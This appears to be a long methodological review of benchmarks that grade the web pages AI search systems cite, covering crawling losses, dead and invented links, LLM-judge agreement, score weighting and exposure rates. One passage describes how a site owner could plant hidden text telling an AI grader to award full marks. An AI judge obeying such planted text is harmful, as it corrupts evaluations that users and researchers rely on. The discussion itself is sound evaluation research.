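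In one example, a supplement's maker wrote an article about its product and paid a news site to publish it. The page discloses this in a banner and a notice, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the article for an independent review by the newspaper. In another example, the address ruralschools.org once belonged to a rural education organisation and now leads to a page about the Hong Kong lottery. The manual uses an archived copy of the old site to show what changed.

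Most of SourceBench's metrics reward things that readers can see without leaving the page, which are also the easiest to fake. A very polished page might even give readers less reason to look elsewhere. Google's approach is also better for honest amateurs, because its raters don't mark down ordinary people, such as the bicycle mechanic, just because nobody has written about them.

Few readers will research every site they visit, and they don't need to for a recipe. But for a drug dose or an investment, one search about the site is probably more useful than another five minutes reading the page.

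### Three meanings of "user-centred"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for three different things.

| Meaning | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What users prefer | Votes, as in Search Arena | Irrelevant links do almost as well as supporting ones |
| What experts think users need | Written rules and graders, as in SourceBench and Google's manual | The experts may be wrong about users |
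| What helps users catch errors | Experiments with planted errors | Slow to repeat for every new system |

SourceBench measures what experts think users need. Jin and colleagues say they want to give higher scores to the sources that users are most likely to appreciate and read, which sounds more like preference, but they didn't ask any users. They based the rubric on earlier research and Google's manual, and two graduate students graded the 45 pages used to tune and test the judge. They report that better author scores went with worse answers on the multi-hop questions. They defend the author metric by saying that people are more willing to check pages by established authors, which is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it.

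Google's ratings also depend on what trained people think users need. Raters have to represent the people in their area and set aside their own opinions. The ratings don't directly influence ranking, but they help Google evaluate its ranking systems (Google, 2023). Google can also compare the raters' judgments with what users do. Rijo reports that in 2023 Google ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic alongside 719,326 search quality tests. SourceBench has no comparable check against user behavior, so the benchmark wouldn't show if its rubric were wrong about readers.

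### Testing whether a page helps

The third meaning matters most for the human verifier argument, and it is testable. Aral and colleagues describe two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task. When the AI was right, people were about as accurate as with ordinary search, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much. Highlighting how confident the AI was reduced this overreliance without slowing people down. A similar experiment could vary the cited page.

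The researchers would start with a set of answers and the pages they cite, then plant errors in half of the answers, such as a wrong dose or date. Each participant would see one answer at a time, with a link to one of three versions of the page:

- the original
- a tidy version with the same text, a clear date and no advertisements
- a cluttered version with the same text, pop-ups and no date

Participants would then decide whether the page supports the answer. Because the text stays the same and each person's version is chosen at random, any difference in the results would come from the presentation. A larger study could vary the date and the clutter separately.

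The researchers would record the time to reach a verdict and the share of planted errors that people caught. They would also need to count false alarms, since someone who rejected every answer would catch every error. A simple score is

detection = errors caught / errors planted − correct answers rejected / all correct answers

Someone who caught 14 of 20 errors and wrongly rejected 2 of 20 correct answers would score 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Someone who rejected everything would score 0.

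The experiment wouldn't have to be huge. Suppose people catch 60% of the errors with cluttered pages and 70% with tidy ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

n = 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

judgments of planted errors for each version. If each participant judged ten planted errors, that would be 36 people per version, although the real number should be higher because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Ding and colleagues paid their participants two dollars each, so 303 people cost them about $600 before fees.

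A second set of questions should use pages that are wrong and answers that repeat their errors faithfully. Participants would judge whether each claim is true and could open other sites, and the researchers would record whether they did. This would show whether a named author or a link to the original study helps people spot a bad page or just reassures them. If a signal reassures people equally on good and bad pages, it shouldn't earn a page any marks for helping the reader.

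SourceBench's judge could then score all the pages, and the researchers could see which of the eight metrics predict that people will check faster and catch more errors. If layout saved people time but didn't help them catch errors, it would belong in a separate column. The researchers could also use the results to replace the current weights, which Jin and colleagues chose without data from readers.

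People in an experiment check answers because someone has told them to, so one group should use the answers for a task without being told to check. How often people check may matter more than how the pages are laid out. Suppose people check 10% of wrong answers, close to the overall rate of checking in Ding and colleagues' study. If tidier pages helped checkers catch 70% of the errors they check instead of 60%, the share of all errors caught would rise only from 6% to 7%. Doubling the rate of checking without tidying the pages would raise it to 12%.

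The AI company can influence that rate more easily than the owner of the cited page can. Aral and colleagues recommend that every important claim in an AI answer link directly to the passage that supports it. Such links would make checking quicker and take the reader past some of the clutter that SourceBench penalises.

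## Collecting the pages and grading them by machine

A benchmark can score a cited page only after software has found the link in the answer, downloaded the page and passed its text to a judge. In one example from CiteTrace, someone on Stack Exchange's Medical Sciences community asked what definition of "significant" would make it true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 replied that about 99.4% did not die, but that counting only deaths as significant ignores millions of severe illnesses. It linked to an archived page of estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

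Seo and colleagues extracted the sentence and the address, downloaded 4,861 characters of text from the page and gave both to their LLM judge. The citation scored 5 for alignment, 5 for suitability and 1 for fidelity, the score for a claim that the page doesn't contain. About 40% of the citations the team collected dropped out before the final scoring.

### Finding the link and its sentence

The five companies in CiteTrace return citations in different formats. Anthropic and Google return each citation as a block of data with its own text. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity put a marker in the answer, so Seo and colleagues took the two sentences before each marker. Those sentences can include a claim that belongs to another link, or to none. Seo and colleagues accept this because two sentences are unlikely to miss the claim the page is meant to support, but it probably lowers the fidelity scores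 of the three companies that use markers.

A bigger question is whether the judge saw Claude's own sentences or excerpts from the pages they cite. The team says it took the text of Anthropic's citations from a field called "cited_text". In Anthropic's interface, that field holds an excerpt from the web page, like the 150 characters about Claude Shannon in the manual's example, and the model's own sentence is in a different field. If the judge compared the excerpt with the page it came from, Claude would nearly always pass. The two Claude models do have the lowest fidelity failure rates of the ten, at 12–13%. But the team also describes the text as part of the model's response. The released data include the models' answers, so anyone could check whether Claude's "cited sentences" appear in them.

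### Pages that a system found but didn't cite

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured how much a grader misses by looking only at cited pages. They analysed about 14,000 answers that members of the public got from search-augmented models on the LMArena platform in March and April 2025. For each answer they calculated an "attribution gap":

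gap = relevant pages in the search log − pages cited in the answer

| Models | Median pages in log | Median pages cited | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |
| Google Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |

A grader who sees only the pages Sonar cites therefore sees about half of what its search returned. Strauss and colleagues call the uncited half exploitation, because the system uses a publisher's work without credit. That may be too strong, since a log lists the pages the search returned but doesn't identify which ones shaped the answer. The log can also be incomplete. GPT-4o appears to cite everything it finds, but 7% of its citations point to addresses missing from its log, and the team suspects that OpenAI removes most uncited pages before developers see the list.

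The Gemini figure probably depends on where Strauss and colleagues looked for citations. They counted links and numbered references in the text of the answer, but Google's developer interface returns citations in a separate field. Seo and colleagues looked in that field a year later and found 189,166 citations in 11,200 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model had changed by then, but such a large difference suggests that many of the earlier answers had citations that a developer could have displayed.

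### Answers that leave nothing to grade

In CiteTrace, 8,069 of the 112,000 answers (7.2%) had no citations. (An appendix gives 10.3% without explaining the difference.) The averages exclude these answers, even though they leave readers with no sources to check. A model that cites a page only when it finds an excellent one could therefore score higher than a model that always cites something.

The losses grow when the team tries to download the pages. Only 86,788 answers have at least one citation that reached the final scoring, so nearly 23% have none. Going by the published averages, CiteTrace's scores cover about 96% of Sonar's answers but only about 59% of GPT-5's and 55% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Jin and colleagues don't report how many answers in SourceBench had no links. A benchmark should publish this number next to every average, because otherwise readers can't tell a careful system from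 one that rarely cites anything.

### The developer's version and the user's version

Most large studies send questions through a developer interface, which is quicker than typing them into a website. Seo and colleagues gave all ten models the same short instructions to use the search tool and answer accurately and comprehensively. The companies' own apps have different instructions and may use different search settings, so their users may see different links.

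Grossman and colleagues tested this for Google. They collected results for 100 queries simultaneously through SerpAPI, a commercial service that automates Google searches, and a signed-in Chrome browser. They compared the lists using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical lists. For AI Overviews, the overlap between the browser and the service was 0.67, the same as between two runs of the service. For ordinary results, the overlaps were 0.79 and 0.81, respectively. The service therefore seems a fair substitute for a person searching Google. This is little evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, and neither SourceBench nor CiteTrace includes a similar check for chat assistants.

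### Pages the crawler can't open

Seo and colleagues downloaded pages with a software-controlled browser, allowing up to 15 seconds per page. They followed redirects, removed tracking codes from the addresses and obeyed websites' rules about robots. They then converted each page to plain text, kept up to 50,000 characters and threw out error messages. This worked for 58.3% of the 396,670 different addresses, and the failures were not random.

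| Type of site | Share of addresses that failed |
|---|---|
| Forums and question-and-answer sites | 67.9% |
| Social media and blogs | 55.0% |
| Academic sites | 37.0% |
| Government and nonprofit sites | 33.3% |
| Commercial and other sites | 28.6% |
| News sites | 19.6% |

Nearly half of the pages that couldn't be collected block robots or need a full browser to display. As a result, forums fell from 16.6% of the addresses to 8.6% of the pages the judge could read. Seo and colleagues argue that the rates of unsuitable sources they report are therefore lower bounds, because forums and blogs are the sources most likely to be unsuitable.

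That holds for medicine but not for programming, where forums get the top mark for suitability. The crawler also lost good pages. PDFs and Office documents made up 26.1% of the failed addresses, and many were research papers and official reports. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that losing them makes sources look less suitable than they are, which contradicts the claim of a lower bound. The effect is probably largest for GPT-5 and Sonar, because PDFs make up 16.8% and 15.4% of their citations.

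Of the citations that were scored, 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source. The rate for all citations would be about 16% if every unscored citation were suitable, and about 56% if every one were unsuitable. The true rate is probably much closer to 27% than to either extreme, but nobody knows whether it is higher or lower than 27%.

A better crawler would help, especially one that reads PDFs. Scoring suitability also requires less of the page than scoring fidelity does, so a grader could score many blocked pages for suitability without opening them. For example, the address of a Reddit link shows that it leads to a forum.

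### Dead links

Seo and colleagues found that the share of cited links that were unreachable ranged from 2.1% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro to 15.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, when asked which parts of the United States will have a better climate in future, GPT-5 cited the government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source, but its website had shut down in June 2025, months before the test.

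The count of unreachable links probably includes many live pages. It covers about 75,900 citations across the ten models, but failed address lookups, server errors and timeouts account for only about 26,200 of them. The rest must have failed in some other way, perhaps by returning an empty page, which can be the crawler's fault. Google's links also pass through a redirect that the crawler has to resolve first. If some redirects stopped working, live pages would be counted as unreachable, which could explain why both Gemini models have unreachable rates above 14% when no other model has more than about 5%.

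The way a benchmark treats links its crawler can't open can change a score considerably. Suppose a system cites ten pages, and eight score 90 out of 100 but the crawler can't open the other two. Leaving those two out gives an average of 90. Giving them a 1 on every SourceBench metric, which equals 20 out of 100, gives an average of 76. The lower score is fairer if the pages are dead, because readers can't open them either, but the higher score is fairer if the pages only block crawlers.

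Under SourceBench's rubric, the judge should give a page a 1 for relevance after a "technical failure" and penalise most pages with fewer than 300 characters of text. A short notice asking visitors to prove they're human could trigger both rules. Jin and colleagues don't report how many pages their crawler failed to open or what they did with them, so readers can't tell whether this affected any system's score.

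### Invented addresses

A dead link may have worked once, or the model may have made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to tell these apart with the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. When an address failed to load, they looked for an archived copy. They called the link stale if they found one and hallucinated if they didn't.

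| System | All failed links | No archived copy | Archived copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Deep research systems run many searches and write long reports. Google's system averaged 113 links per question, so at these rates a typical report would contain about 15 addresses that may never have existed. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

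The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Most of the links that failed for OpenAI's deep research had once worked, so a fresher search index would help. GPT-4o's failed links look like addresses the model made up, although the sample was small, with about 34 failures among 387 links.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, but their method can also overcount. The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, and the method counts these as invented once they go offline. This is more likely to happen to an obscure clinic's page than to a national newspaper's.

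The team handled blocked pages more carefully than most. Academic publishers often refuse automated requests, so the researchers did not count refused links as failures, and a check with a real browser found that 99.7% of these links worked. Reddit, which limits automated checks, could have distorted the results even more because it supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links. Counting all of those links as dead would have raised the model's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%, but spot checks found that the pages opened normally.

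Models can fix many failed links themselves if they have a way to check them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that checks links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of failed links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

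A source-level benchmark could run the same program as soon as an answer arrives. It should report invented, dead and blocked links separately, because only invented links are clearly the model's error, and blocked links may work for a reader.

### Pages that change after the answer

Even if a link still works, the page may have changed by the time the crawler fetches it. Suppose someone asks whether it will rain in Boston tomorrow, and the answer correctly repeats the forecast on a linked weather page. If the crawler fetches that page two days later, it will find a new forecast, and the judge may mark the answer as a misquote. Pages with prices, sports results or news have the same problem. For example, a page cited for a trenchcoat under $50 may list a higher price after a sale ends.

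The remedy is to save a dated copy of each page when the answer arrives. Other researchers can then check the scores, and a team that switches to a better judge can grade the same text again without confusing the effect of the new judge with changes to the pages.

But saved copies are hard to share. Seo and colleagues published addresses, answers and scores but withheld the pages because they couldn't review every website's terms. Outsiders who want to repeat the fidelity scoring have to download the pages again, and some have since changed or disappeared. The team could at least publish the time of each download and a digital fingerprint of the text, which would show whether a new copy matches the old one.

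### Asking the same question twice

A system may also choose different pages when a search is repeated. In the repeated searches by Grossman and colleagues, rank-biased overlap was lower for AI Overviews and Gemini than for ordinary results. The team also used Jaccard similarity, which ignores order and divides the number of pages that appear on both lists by the number of distinct pages across the two. It was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two lists of ten with these scores would share roughly nine, eight and six pages, respectively.

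Moving the search from New Jersey to Texas made almost no difference. Switching between a phone and a desktop lowered the rank-biased overlap for AI Overviews from 0.69 to 0.53, partly because AI Overviews cite about one more source on phones. Researchers should therefore report which device their benchmark imitates.

When Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to queries, the AI Overviews whose sources changed most also tended to change most in wording (a correlation of 0.62). Combining the links from one run with the answer from another would therefore make some answers appear to misquote their sources when they hadn't.

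Neither of the two main benchmarks measures this variation. Seo and colleagues describe their results as stable because the failure rates in the two halves of the collection period differ by less than five points. But they asked each model each question only once, so the halves contain different answers, and about 86% of the scored citations come from the second half. Jin and colleagues also don't report how much scores vary between runs. Repeating even 20 questions five times would show how much a system's score varies by chance.

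### SourceBench's judge

Once a page's text is ready, SourceBench passes it to Qwen-Plus, a language model from Alibaba, which has no system among the twelve in the test. Jin and colleagues give the model the whole page, because its scores got much worse when they tried summaries or shorter pieces. They use separate prompts for three groups of metrics, so that the instructions and the page fit together more easily:

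- The content prompt covers relevance, accuracy and objectivity. It includes the question, the address, the text and the text's length.
- The metadata prompt covers freshness, author, owner and domain authority. It includes the current date.
- The layout prompt includes the address, text and length, but not the question.

Each prompt contains the rubric and three or four graded examples, such as the laptop review and the Mahout manual. The judge returns a mark and a short reason for it. A person can read the reason and spot mistakes that the mark alone would not show.

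Under the freshness rule, the judge should look first for a "last updated" date that came with the search result, then for a publication date, and only then for clues in the text. Not all search tools supply these dates, so two systems could cite the same page and get different freshness marks.

The extracted text leaves out most of what matters for judging layout. It doesn't show how large an advertisement is, whether it covers the article, or whether a video plays automatically. The layout score also depends on the software that extracted the text. CiteTrace's crawler tries a program designed to keep the main article and remove menus and other clutter. If SourceBench used that program, the Healthgrades page that got a 2 for its repeated menu items might get a 5. A screenshot would be a much better basis for this score, and current models can read images.

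Giving the judge a page's full text also means that a website owner could add hidden text instructing AI graders to award full marks. The prompts that Jin and colleagues published include no instruction to ignore such text.

### Does it agree with people?

Jin and colleagues compared the judge's marks on the 45 test pages with the average of the two graduate students' marks, using the mean absolute error:

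MAE = (|j₁ − h₁| + |j₂ − h₂| + … + |jₙ − hₙ|) / n

Here j is the judge's mark for a page, h is the students' average and n is 45. The team's table lists errors of 0.91 for freshness, 0.56 for relevance and 0.54 for ownership, although the team writes that the error stays within 0.5 points on every metric. The table also gives an overall average of 0.20, but the eight errors average 0.52. The 0.20 may be the error in a page's combined score, where a mark that is too high on one metric can offset one that is too low on another.

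An error of 0.5 on a five-point scale may not take much skill to achieve. If people gave ten pages three 5s, five 4s and two 3s, a judge that gave every page a 4 without reading it would have an error of exactly 0.5. This comparison matters because most of SourceBench's average scores are close to 4, but the team doesn't make it.

How closely the two students agreed also matters, but the team doesn't report it. A judge within 0.5 of their average would be doing as well as either student if they usually differed by a full point, but the same error would be disappointing if they almost always agreed. Some error is unavoidable because the judge can give only whole marks. When one student gives a 4 and the other a 5, the judge must miss their average by at least half a point.

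The examples in the prompts also came from the 45 pages. Jin and colleagues used the students' grades to choose the examples that brought the judge's grades closest to the human ones, a process they call fine-tuning. The published errors were therefore measured on pages the team had already used to adjust the judge, and errors on new pages are probably larger. Holding back half of the pages for a final test would have avoided this, but 22 or 23 pages would be too few to test eight metrics across five types of question.

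Averaging scores across hundreds of pages cancels out most random errors but leaves consistent ones. If a consistent error affects one kind of website more than others, it can change how the AI systems rank.

### CiteTrace's larger test

Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label the user's need, the page's purpose, its subject, its type of publisher, and whether it supports the sentence. For each of these five tasks, three people labelled 200 samples, and the team compared the model's labels with the majority label.

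They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of samples on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For publisher type, the model agreed with people on 83.0% of samples, and chance would produce about 16.7%, so κ = (0.830 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) ≈ 0.80. The main text gives a range of 0.788 to 0.879 across the five tasks, while the detailed table gives 0.796 to 0.862. Both ranges show good agreement. This test is much stronger than SourceBench's. The team also reports that the three people agreed well with one another.

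Still, the samples have a different mix of labels from the real data. The team included extra examples of rare labels, and judging from the figures, each of the six page purposes appeared about equally often. In the full dataset, 73.1% of citations are labelled "inform" and only 0.8% "opine". Even with a high kappa on a balanced sample, the model could wrongly label one "inform" page in a hundred as "opine", and those mistakes would make up 0.7% of all citations, almost as much as the current total for "opine".

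The fidelity test has a similar gap, because its sample included only four "fabricated" cases from each model, although the judge gave that label to 186,867 citations. Four cases per model are too few to show whether the judge is harsher on some models than others.

GPT-5's Covid citation suggests that it sometimes is too harsh. The CDC page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, so the share of infected people who did not die is

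1 − 921,000 / 146,600,000 ≈ 99.4%

That is GPT-5's figure. The page also lists 7.5 million hospitalisations, which fits the remark about millions of severe illnesses. Seo and colleagues call the citation a clear failure because they searched the page for four phrases, including "99.4%" and "did not die", and found none of them. They note that the model calculated the figure itself. But a reader with a calculator could confirm it from the page in a few seconds, so a score of 1 for an invented claim seems wrong. GPT-5 should have shown the division, and a 4 might have been fair.

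On this scale, a sentence that states the opposite of its source gets a 3. The 8,269 citations with that score therefore pass, even though many readers would consider them worse than an unsupported sentence.

### When a model judges credibility

Besides assigning labels, SourceBench's judge has to decide how reputable a website is. Other studies have found patterns in how language models do this. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose reviewers assess news sites.

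The models identified 85–97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini, which CiteTrace later used, classified 33% of them as unreliable. It also classified 75% of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium as unreliable, compared with about half for Gemini 1.5 Flash. So the models agree with experts on the obvious cases but don't agree consistently with experts or each other on the middle ones, where a five-point scale requires precise grading.

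All three models also misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Reliability here is based on NewsGuard's ratings, which some people dispute, and the models were given only a homepage and no rubric. But a similar tendency in SourceBench's judge would lower the scores of systems that cite conservative newspapers on debate questions. Jin and colleagues cite this study to support several of their rules but report no test for political bias.

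The three models are now old, but newer ones also misjudge some kinds of content. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four models genuine news stories and counted how often they labelled the stories fake. DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment news than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Lai recommends reporting false alarms separately for each genre, because a single accuracy figure would hide such differences. SourceBench could likewise report false alarms separately for shops, forums and small local sites.

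Replacing the judge may therefore change which pages lose marks, even if both judges have the same average error. To find where the marks depend on the judge, a second model from another company could grade a few hundred of the pages, and people could then check the disagreements.

The wording of the prompt can also matter. When Lai told DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news, its false alarms fell by about half, with no detectable drop in the number of fake stories it caught, but GPT-5.2 barely improved. SourceBench's prompt for scoring authors and owners gives the judge the role of a "digital forensic auditor", which might lead a model to give ordinary small websites lower scores. Grading the same pages again with a neutral role would be an easy way to test this.

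## Turning page scores into a comparison of systems

SourceBench gives each page eight marks from 1 to 5, but a ranking needs one number per system. Jin and colleagues average each metric over a system's pages, then combine the eight averages into a score out of 100:

score = 20 × [1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + objectivity) + (freshness + owner + author + domain + layout)] / 9.5

The 9.5 is the sum of the weights, three at 1.5 and five at 1. For GPT-5, the calculation is

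content = 3.923 + 4.772 + 4.547 = 13.242

page signals = 4.490 + 4.793 + 4.433 + 4.736 + 4.016 = 22.468

score = 20 × (1.5 × 13.242 + 22.468) / 9.5 ≈ 89.1

One extra mark for accuracy adds 3.2 points to the score, and one for layout adds 2.1. The scale starts at 20, so a score of 80 is only 60 points above the minimum.

### What the weights do

Jin and colleagues say they weight content above page signals in a ratio of 3 to 2. The ratio applies to individual metrics, so each content metric has a weight of 1.5 and each page signal a weight of 1. Because there are five page signals and only three content metrics, the signals still carry 5/9.5, or 53%, of the total. Each content metric would need a weight of 2.5 for content to carry 60%, as a reader might expect from "3 to 2".

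The choice matters most for systems that do well on one group and badly on the other.

| System | Content average | Page-signal average | Score | Rank | Rank with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.41 | 4.49 | 89.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.27 | 4.09 | 83.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gensee | 4.25 | 3.95 | 81.8 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 4.03 | 81.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.08 | 4.05 | 81.3 | 5 | 4 |

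Gensee is third of the twelve systems on content and last on page signals. If all eight metrics counted equally, it would drop to fifth, although only 0.007 of a mark would separate third place from fifth. Giving content more weight is reasonable, and nothing suggests that the team chose a weight of 1.5 to help Gensee. But the corresponding author has a link to Gensee, so it would be better if its rank didn't depend on a weight the team hasn't justified.

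In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues connected two DeepSeek models, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't, to the search tools Gensee and Tavily. They report that the non-reasoning model with Gensee came first with 75.99, just ahead of the reasoning model with Tavily, with 75.82. The formula doesn't give these scores, but it matches all four published totals almost exactly if domain authority is left out of the sum and the divisor is still 9.5. With domain authority restored, the reasoning model with Tavily comes first, by 85.6 to 85.4. Both gaps are too small to mean much, but the paper's claim that good search can outperform reasoning relies on the original order.

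### Metrics that move together

The scores for owner, author and domain tend to rise and fall together, while freshness is almost unrelated to the rest. Jin and colleagues found that the three content scores form a second cluster.

Correlated metrics can move the total more than their weights suggest. If three metrics have the same standard deviation s, and each pair has the same correlation ρ, then

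standard deviation of their sum = s × √(3 + 6ρ)

For unrelated metrics, this is about 1.7s. With an illustrative correlation of 0.7, it is about 2.7s, because high scores tend to occur together, as do low ones.

For example, GPT-5 leads Grok by 5.6 points under the formula, and 2.8 of those come from the owner, author and domain metrics. The content metrics add only 1.4, because GPT-5 does better on accuracy and objectivity but loses 1.3 points on relevance.

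This is double counting only if the metrics reward the same fact twice. A newspaper's reputation and its published address are different facts, and a reader might want to know both. But if the judge infers the owner's openness from the newspaper's fame, the second mark adds nothing. Averaging the three marks and counting the result once would limit the problem. GPT-5 would then score 88.1 and lead Grok by 4.8 points, so its first place doesn't depend on double counting.

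The judge may produce some of the correlation. It scores the metrics in each cluster together, so a good impression of a page could raise all of them. Freshness is evidence against this, since the judge scores it alongside the author and owner, but an overall impression is less likely to affect how the judge scores a date. Scoring each metric in a separate call for a few hundred pages would show whether the judge contributes to the correlation.

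Freshness is unrelated to the other metrics, so it can also reorder systems that are otherwise close. It has this influence even though it is the metric on which the judge agreed least with people. Gemini 3 Pro has the freshest pages of the twelve systems and Google Search the oldest, a difference worth 1.4 points. Without freshness, Google's lead over Gemini 3 Pro would grow from 0.6 points to 2.3, and Google would pass Exa for sixth place.

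### How far to trust a rank

The systems ranked third to twelfth score between 78.3 and 81.8, a range of 3.5 points out of 100, or 0.18 on the five-point scale. Jin and colleagues publish no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell which of these differences would hold for a new set of questions.

Suppose again that the gap between two systems varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 100 questions, the standard error of the average gap is 1 point, so gaps of up to about 2 points could easily be due to chance. On this assumption, GPT-5's lead over Grok is too large to put down easily to chance, but Grok's 1.6-point lead over Gensee is not. Among the ten systems from third place down, only 14 of the 45 pairs are more than 2 points apart, and no two systems next to each other in the ranking are. With 45 comparisons, a couple of gaps that size would probably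 appear even if all ten systems were equally good.

The team could replace this guess with a bootstrap, which needs no new data:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate every system's score and rank on that set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Publish the range that contains 95% of each system's ranks.

Each draw should select questions rather than individual pages, because pages cited for the same question tend to resemble each other. Treating a system's 333 or so pages as independent would make the ranking look more certain than it is. If Tavily's rank varied from seventh to twelfth across draws, calling it "last" would be misleading.

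The ranking also depends on how the team averages the page scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall score of 81.3, but its scores on the five query types average only 79.7. Each type has 20 questions, so the two figures should match if every question counts equally. The overall score probably averages over pages, which gives more weight to questions that produced more links. Counting the five types equally would move Claude from fifth to sixth and Gensee from third to fourth.

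### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The judge's marks differ from people's by about half a mark per metric, which sounds alarming when ten systems fit within 0.18. But if the errors are random, they nearly vanish in the average. An average error of 0.52 implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.65, and over 333 pages that shrinks to

0.65 / √333 ≈ 0.04 of a mark

A judge that overrates every page by the same amount doesn't change the ranking either. If it gave each page half a mark too much, all the scores would rise by 10 points (ignoring pages already at the maximum).

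By contrast, suppose the judge scores online shops half a mark too low on every metric, which lowers each shop page's total by 10 points. If shops make up 30% of one system's citations and 10% of another's, the first system loses 2 points relative to the second. That is more than half the gap between third place and twelfth, and grading more pages wouldn't reduce this error.

The official leaderboard solves only part of this problem. The public release of SourceBench includes fixed code for the metrics, and WukLab's team judges every official entry, so developers can't choose a judge or weights that favor their own systems. But a new system that relies on small specialist sites could still lose points because the judge scores those sites too low.

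### What an average hides

A system whose pages all score 80 has almost the same average as a system with nine pages at 87 and one at 20, but a reader who opens the page scoring 20 gets a much worse source. Response-level exposure, the share of answers with at least one bad citation, is designed to capture this difference.

If each citation fails with probability p, independently of the others, and every answer has n citations, then

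exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In CiteTrace, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations fail on fidelity, and its answers average 12.7 scored citations. If failures were independent, about 83% of its answers (1 − 0.869^12.7) would contain at least one, but Seo and colleagues observed 62.9%. The formula also overestimates this share for other models.

| Model | Scored citations per answer | Citations that fail on fidelity | Exposure by the formula | Observed exposure |
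|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 50% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 83% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 99% | 87.8% |

Part of the gap exists because the number of citations varies between answers. If half of Sonnet's answers had 5 citations and half had 20.4, the average would still be 12.7, but the formula would give an exposure of about 72%. Extra citations add little exposure to an answer that already has many, because it probably contains a failure already.

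The rest of the gap suggests that failures cluster. Some answers contain several and others none, perhaps because a model misreads one page and cites it repeatedly, or because few good pages exist for a question. Sonnet's affected answers contain an average of about 2.6 failures, compared with 2.0 under the simple formula. Clustering means that fewer people see a failure, but those who do see more of them.

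Unsuitable sources cluster even more. With 31.7% of Sonnet's citations failing on suitability, the formula gives an exposure of 99%, but the observed figure is 70.6%. The scoring rules explain some of this clustering, since a page about cooking or travel can't fail on suitability and a medical page easily can. The risk is therefore probably above 70.6% for someone who asks mostly medical questions and below it for someone who asks about recipes.

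AI Overviews show a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues split them into individual claims, about 13 per Overview, and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. If these failures were independent, about 22% of Overviews would have no unsupported claims, but 41.9% had none.

When Seo and colleagues combine all three of their dimensions, the figure ranges from 71.3% of answers for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. This is a share of answers, though they sometimes describe it as the share of users exposed to a misleading citation. Many users never open a link. Someone who opens one of Sonnet's links at random has roughly a 13% chance of finding a fidelity failure, but the 62.9% figure matters more to someone who relies on the whole answer.

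Exposure also penalizes models for citing more. Sonnet and Haiku have nearly the same failure rate per citation, but Sonnet's fidelity exposure is much higher because it gives more than twice as many links. A company could lower its exposure by deleting good links along with bad ones. An answer with one failed citation in twenty also counts the same as an answer in which every citation fails. Reports should therefore give both rates, along with the number of citations per answer.

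The crawler couldn't open some pages, but grading them could only have turned clean answers into affected ones, never the reverse. For the answers that Seo and colleagues graded, the true exposure is therefore at least as high as the observed exposure, apart from the judge's mistakes.

SourceBench could use its existing marks to report exposure, for example as the share of answers that link to at least one page scoring 1 or 2 for accuracy. Deductions are another way to stop good pages from hiding bad ones. Wilde and colleagues plan to deduct points from their source score for fabricated sources and for sources outside their field of competence. Their current score, like CiteTrace's averages, leaves out answers with no sources.

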